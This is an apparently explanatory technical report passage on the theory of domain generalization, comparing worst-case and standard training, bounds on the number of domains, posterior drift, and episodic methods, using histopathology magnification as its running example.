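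| Source domains where B errs on 50% | Probability | B's average error on the sources | Standard training chooses | Worst-case training chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0% | B | B |
| 1 | 3/8 | 16.7% | B | A |
| 2 | 3/8 | 33.3% | A | A |
| 3 | 1/8 | 50% | A | A |

Standard training selects B 50% of the time, and worst-case training selects it 12.5% of the time. With ten source domains, the rates are about 62% for standard training and 0.1% for worst-case training. More domains thus make each kind of training better at meeting its own objective, which for standard training is a low average.

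In general, worst-case training leaves a share of failing domains that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most of the order of

(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

The number d, called the domain shattering dimension, is the size of the largest group of domains on which the available classifiers can produce every pattern of success and failure. Success means an error below τ − α, and failure means an error above τ. If all domains are similar enough, d is 1. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, apart from the logarithmic factor, no method can do much better in general.

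The term log(1/δ)/n reflects the chance that the sampled domains miss a classifier's failures. If a fixed classifier fails in a share s of all domains, the chance that it fails in none of n random domains is (1 − s)ⁿ. With three domains, that chance stays above 5% until s reaches 63%, so a classifier can succeed under three randomly chosen conditions and still fail under most others. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes success in 59 random domains.

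Worst-case training may change little in practice. A network that fits all its training images has almost no loss in any source domain, so its average and worst-case losses are nearly equal. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) cites an earlier finding that, for such networks, worst-case training did no better than strongly regularised standard training. In a test on product reviews, reprinted in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.3% with worst-case training and 54.2% with standard training.

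### Why standard training is close to the best general method

Gouk and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every training method, including episodic ones. Two of the four authors, Da Li and Timothy Hospedales, are among the inventors of both MLDG and Epi-FCR. For any method, there is some distribution over domains on which its excess error shrinks no faster than

1/√(mn) + 1/√n

up to a constant. Standard training already achieves this rate. Without further assumptions, then, no method can improve on it substantially in the worst case, which fits the lack of consistent gains that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found.

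The proof relies on two extreme kinds of problem. In one, there is only a single domain, so the task is ordinary learning from mn images. In the other, every domain consists of one image, so m draws from a domain give m copies of that image, and n domains provide only n different examples. Real hospitals each produce many different images, and a method that exploits regularities among hospitals could still do better in practice.

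Two methods can also have the same rate but differ by a constant factor. Gouk and colleagues describe the constants in their upper and lower bounds as relatively close, but for two-class error, the upper bound is about ten times the lower one if the complexities fall exactly with the square root. A method could therefore halve the excess error of standard training without contradicting the theorem.

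The theorem also doesn't conflict with the example of rules A and B. With enough domains, standard training finds the rule with the lowest average error, as Gouk and colleagues' result implies, and no method can get that average below 25% with those two rules. Standard training fails only if success requires an acceptable error in every domain. The assumptions also differ, because Dwork and colleagues allow the correct label for an image to vary between domains.

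The choice between average and worst case also depends on the network. If it could represent a third rule that made no errors anywhere, both kinds of training would produce that rule, given enough domains. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent such a rule, but it also has more ways to fit three particular domains. Gouk and colleagues therefore recommend stronger regularisation for unseen domains than for new images from familiar ones.

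### Assumptions that reduce the number of domains needed

Suppose that, for every classifier the network could represent, the average loss differs by at most σ between any two domains. Gouk and colleagues show that the bound on the excess error then becomes

2R_images + σ

The term for the number of domains no longer appears. If σ is 0.03, even training on a single source domain adds at most three percentage points to the usual error from having limited images.

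Developers can make σ small by building a network that responds almost identically to an image and a transformed copy of it, such as a resized copy for changes in magnification. This condition must hold for every classifier that training could choose, so finding one stable classifier using the source images is not enough. However, developers can use other, unlabelled images to learn stable features beforehand. This gives a theoretical reason why broad pretraining might help, although it does not show that any existing foundation model has a small σ. Resizing only partly imitates a change of lens, which also changes the visible detail and the field of view.

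In another favourable case, any image that can occur in one domain can occur in all the others, and no image is more than ρ times as likely in one domain as in another. The bound is then

2ρR_images + (ρ − 1) × training error

With ρ = 3 and a training error of 1%, the second term is two percentage points. One source domain can be enough if it has many images and the network fits them well. This might describe hospitals that see the same kinds of image in different proportions, but it cannot describe magnification, because a 400× image never occurs among the 40× ones.

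### When the same image needs different labels

Gouk and colleagues' theorems assume that an image's correct label does not depend on its domain. Under posterior drift, a form of the posterior shift described earlier, the best label for the same image varies between domains, so a classifier that receives only the image cannot give the best label in every domain.

Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of images of one type of ambiguous cell. Pathologists label it as dividing 80% of the time at one hospital and 20% of the time at the other. If a classifier has no information about which hospital an image came from, its predictions will differ from the recorded labels half the time, whatever it predicts. With that information, it can predict each hospital's usual label and be wrong only 20% of the time.

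*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that information about the domain reduces the lowest achievable error by at least

γε/2

Here ε is the probability that two random descriptions of the domain lead to different best labels for the same image. The margin γ is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best labels once the description is known. In the example, ε is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, so the guaranteed reduction is 15 percentage points, while the actual reduction is 30.

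If one classifier is best in every domain, information about the domain cannot reduce the lowest achievable error. The paper argues that most image benchmarks are of this kind, which would help explain why standard training is hard to beat on them. Domain information can still help a classifier that is too simple to represent the best rule. On PACS, adding a description of the picture style to the features of a small DINOv3 network raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3%. With a large CLIP network, accuracy stayed at 98.6%.

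Magnification probably causes little posterior drift, because the whole image usually reveals its magnification. Bayramoglu and colleagues' network recognised it 80% of the time. A single feature can be ambiguous, since a dark disc 20 pixels wide could be a nucleus at 40× but would be a speck about 1 µm across at 400×. But if the whole image always revealed its magnification, one classifier could be best at every magnification.

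Giving the network the microns per pixel could still help when an image contains no obvious clue to its scale. But at an unseen magnification, the network would have to use a number that was absent from its training data. The theorem compares the best possible classifiers with and without such information, and does not cover how a network could learn to use it from three values.

Drift is more likely when hospitals have different labelling habits. Knowing the hospital then helps predict what its pathologists would record, which may not be the correct diagnosis. A developer could also describe a domain by its unlabelled images, though this report would class that as domain adaptation. In a comparable test, the task was to predict star ratings from product reviews by people who were not in the training data. Adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%.

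### Magnifications inside and beyond the training range

In the theorems on interpolation, "inside" has a different meaning from the ordinary one of lying within the range of the source magnifications. In the ordinary sense, a 200× target is inside the range of sources at 40×, 100× and 400×. One would expect it to be easier than a 400× target with sources at 40×, 100× and 200×, which is beyond their range.

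Rosenfeld and colleagues define an interpolation as a mixture of the source domains, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The error on a mixture is the weighted average of the source errors. If those errors are 5%, 8% and 12%, no mixture can have an error above 12%. Extrapolation allows slightly negative weights. If each weight can go down to −0.1, the highest possible value is

1.2 × 12% − 0.1 × 5% − 0.1 × 8% = 13.1%

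The next results concern a game of T rounds. In each round the learner chooses a classifier, an opponent picks a combination of the sources, and the learner retrains on everything seen so far. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single classifier in hindsight. If the opponent can only pick mixtures of the sources, it can force regret to grow at least as fast as log T, and standard training achieves that rate. If the combinations can also have negative weights, regret grows at least as fast as √T when the opponent fixes its choices in advance. Standard training with random noise added to its objective matches this rate, but the required computation can be intractable. The proofs assume that the source losses are strongly convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's weights, which is not true of deep networks.

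Neither definition covers the BreaKHis targets, because no mixture of 100× and 400× images contains 200× images. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that one could instead interpolate the parameters that generate the images. Magnification is such a parameter, but their theorems do not address this case. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adds that new examples of complex data usually fall outside the region spanned by the training examples, and that the same can be true of domains. So 200× may not lie between 100× and 400× in a network's features, even though it does on the microscope's scale.

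A bound from Yeom and colleagues does cover both targets:

target error ≤ Σᵢ πᵢ × (error in source i) + K × W

The weights πᵢ define any mixture of the sources. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the mixture's features would have to move to match the target's. K limits how fast the loss can change as features move. A developer cannot calculate W without target images.

The bound is not necessarily lower for a target inside the range. Suppose each doubling of magnification moves every image's features one unit along a line, and all images at one magnification share the same position. The 200× images are then one unit from both the 100× and the 400× images. Mixing these two sources does not reduce the distance, so W is at least 1. A 400× target is also one unit from its nearest source, 200×, so both targets get the same distance term.

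Proving an advantage for 200× would require a further assumption, such as that the network's behaviour changes steadily between familiar magnifications. That is plausible, and Virchow2 lost little accuracy between its training scales, but none of these theorems proves it. Theorems about random domains do not prove an advantage for 200× either, because they concern a typical new magnification rather than a particular one.

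A developer with 400× images can shrink them to approximate 200× training examples, but enlarging 200× images cannot supply the extra detail that 400× images contain.

### Does any theorem favour episodic training?

None of these theorems shows that episodic training or meta-learning generalises better than standard training. The MLDG derivation shows that its objective rewards gradient agreement, but does not bound the error on a new domain.

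Yeom and colleagues come closest to claiming such an advantage. They argue that standard training is insufficient because it reduces only the source error, while their episodic method, RC-ALIGN, also aligns features between domains. But this argument compares upper bounds, and a method with a lower upper bound can still have a higher error. Their bound on the distance between features also has a more basic problem. It is the sum of

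alignment loss + scatter within the source domains + diameter of the feature space

The diameter is the largest distance between any two points in the space, so the distance between features can never exceed it. The bound would therefore hold without the alignment loss, and reducing that loss to zero cannot bring the bound below the diameter. A separate result shows that a trial step lowers the training objective under idealised conditions, but it applies only to the source domains.

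Zhang and colleagues give a bound for MVDG that tightens as the program samples more training tasks. The bound still includes the distance between source and target, and the extra tasks reuse the same source domains. For example, if the source images cover three magnifications, sampling thousands of tasks adds no images from a fourth.

A theorem favouring episodic training would have to state how the target relates to the sources and prove that an episodic method has a lower error than standard training under that assumption. Dwork and colleagues do something similar for worst-case training. They give an example in which standard training fails and a guarantee for their method. Their method uses neither trial steps nor mismatched parts of a network.
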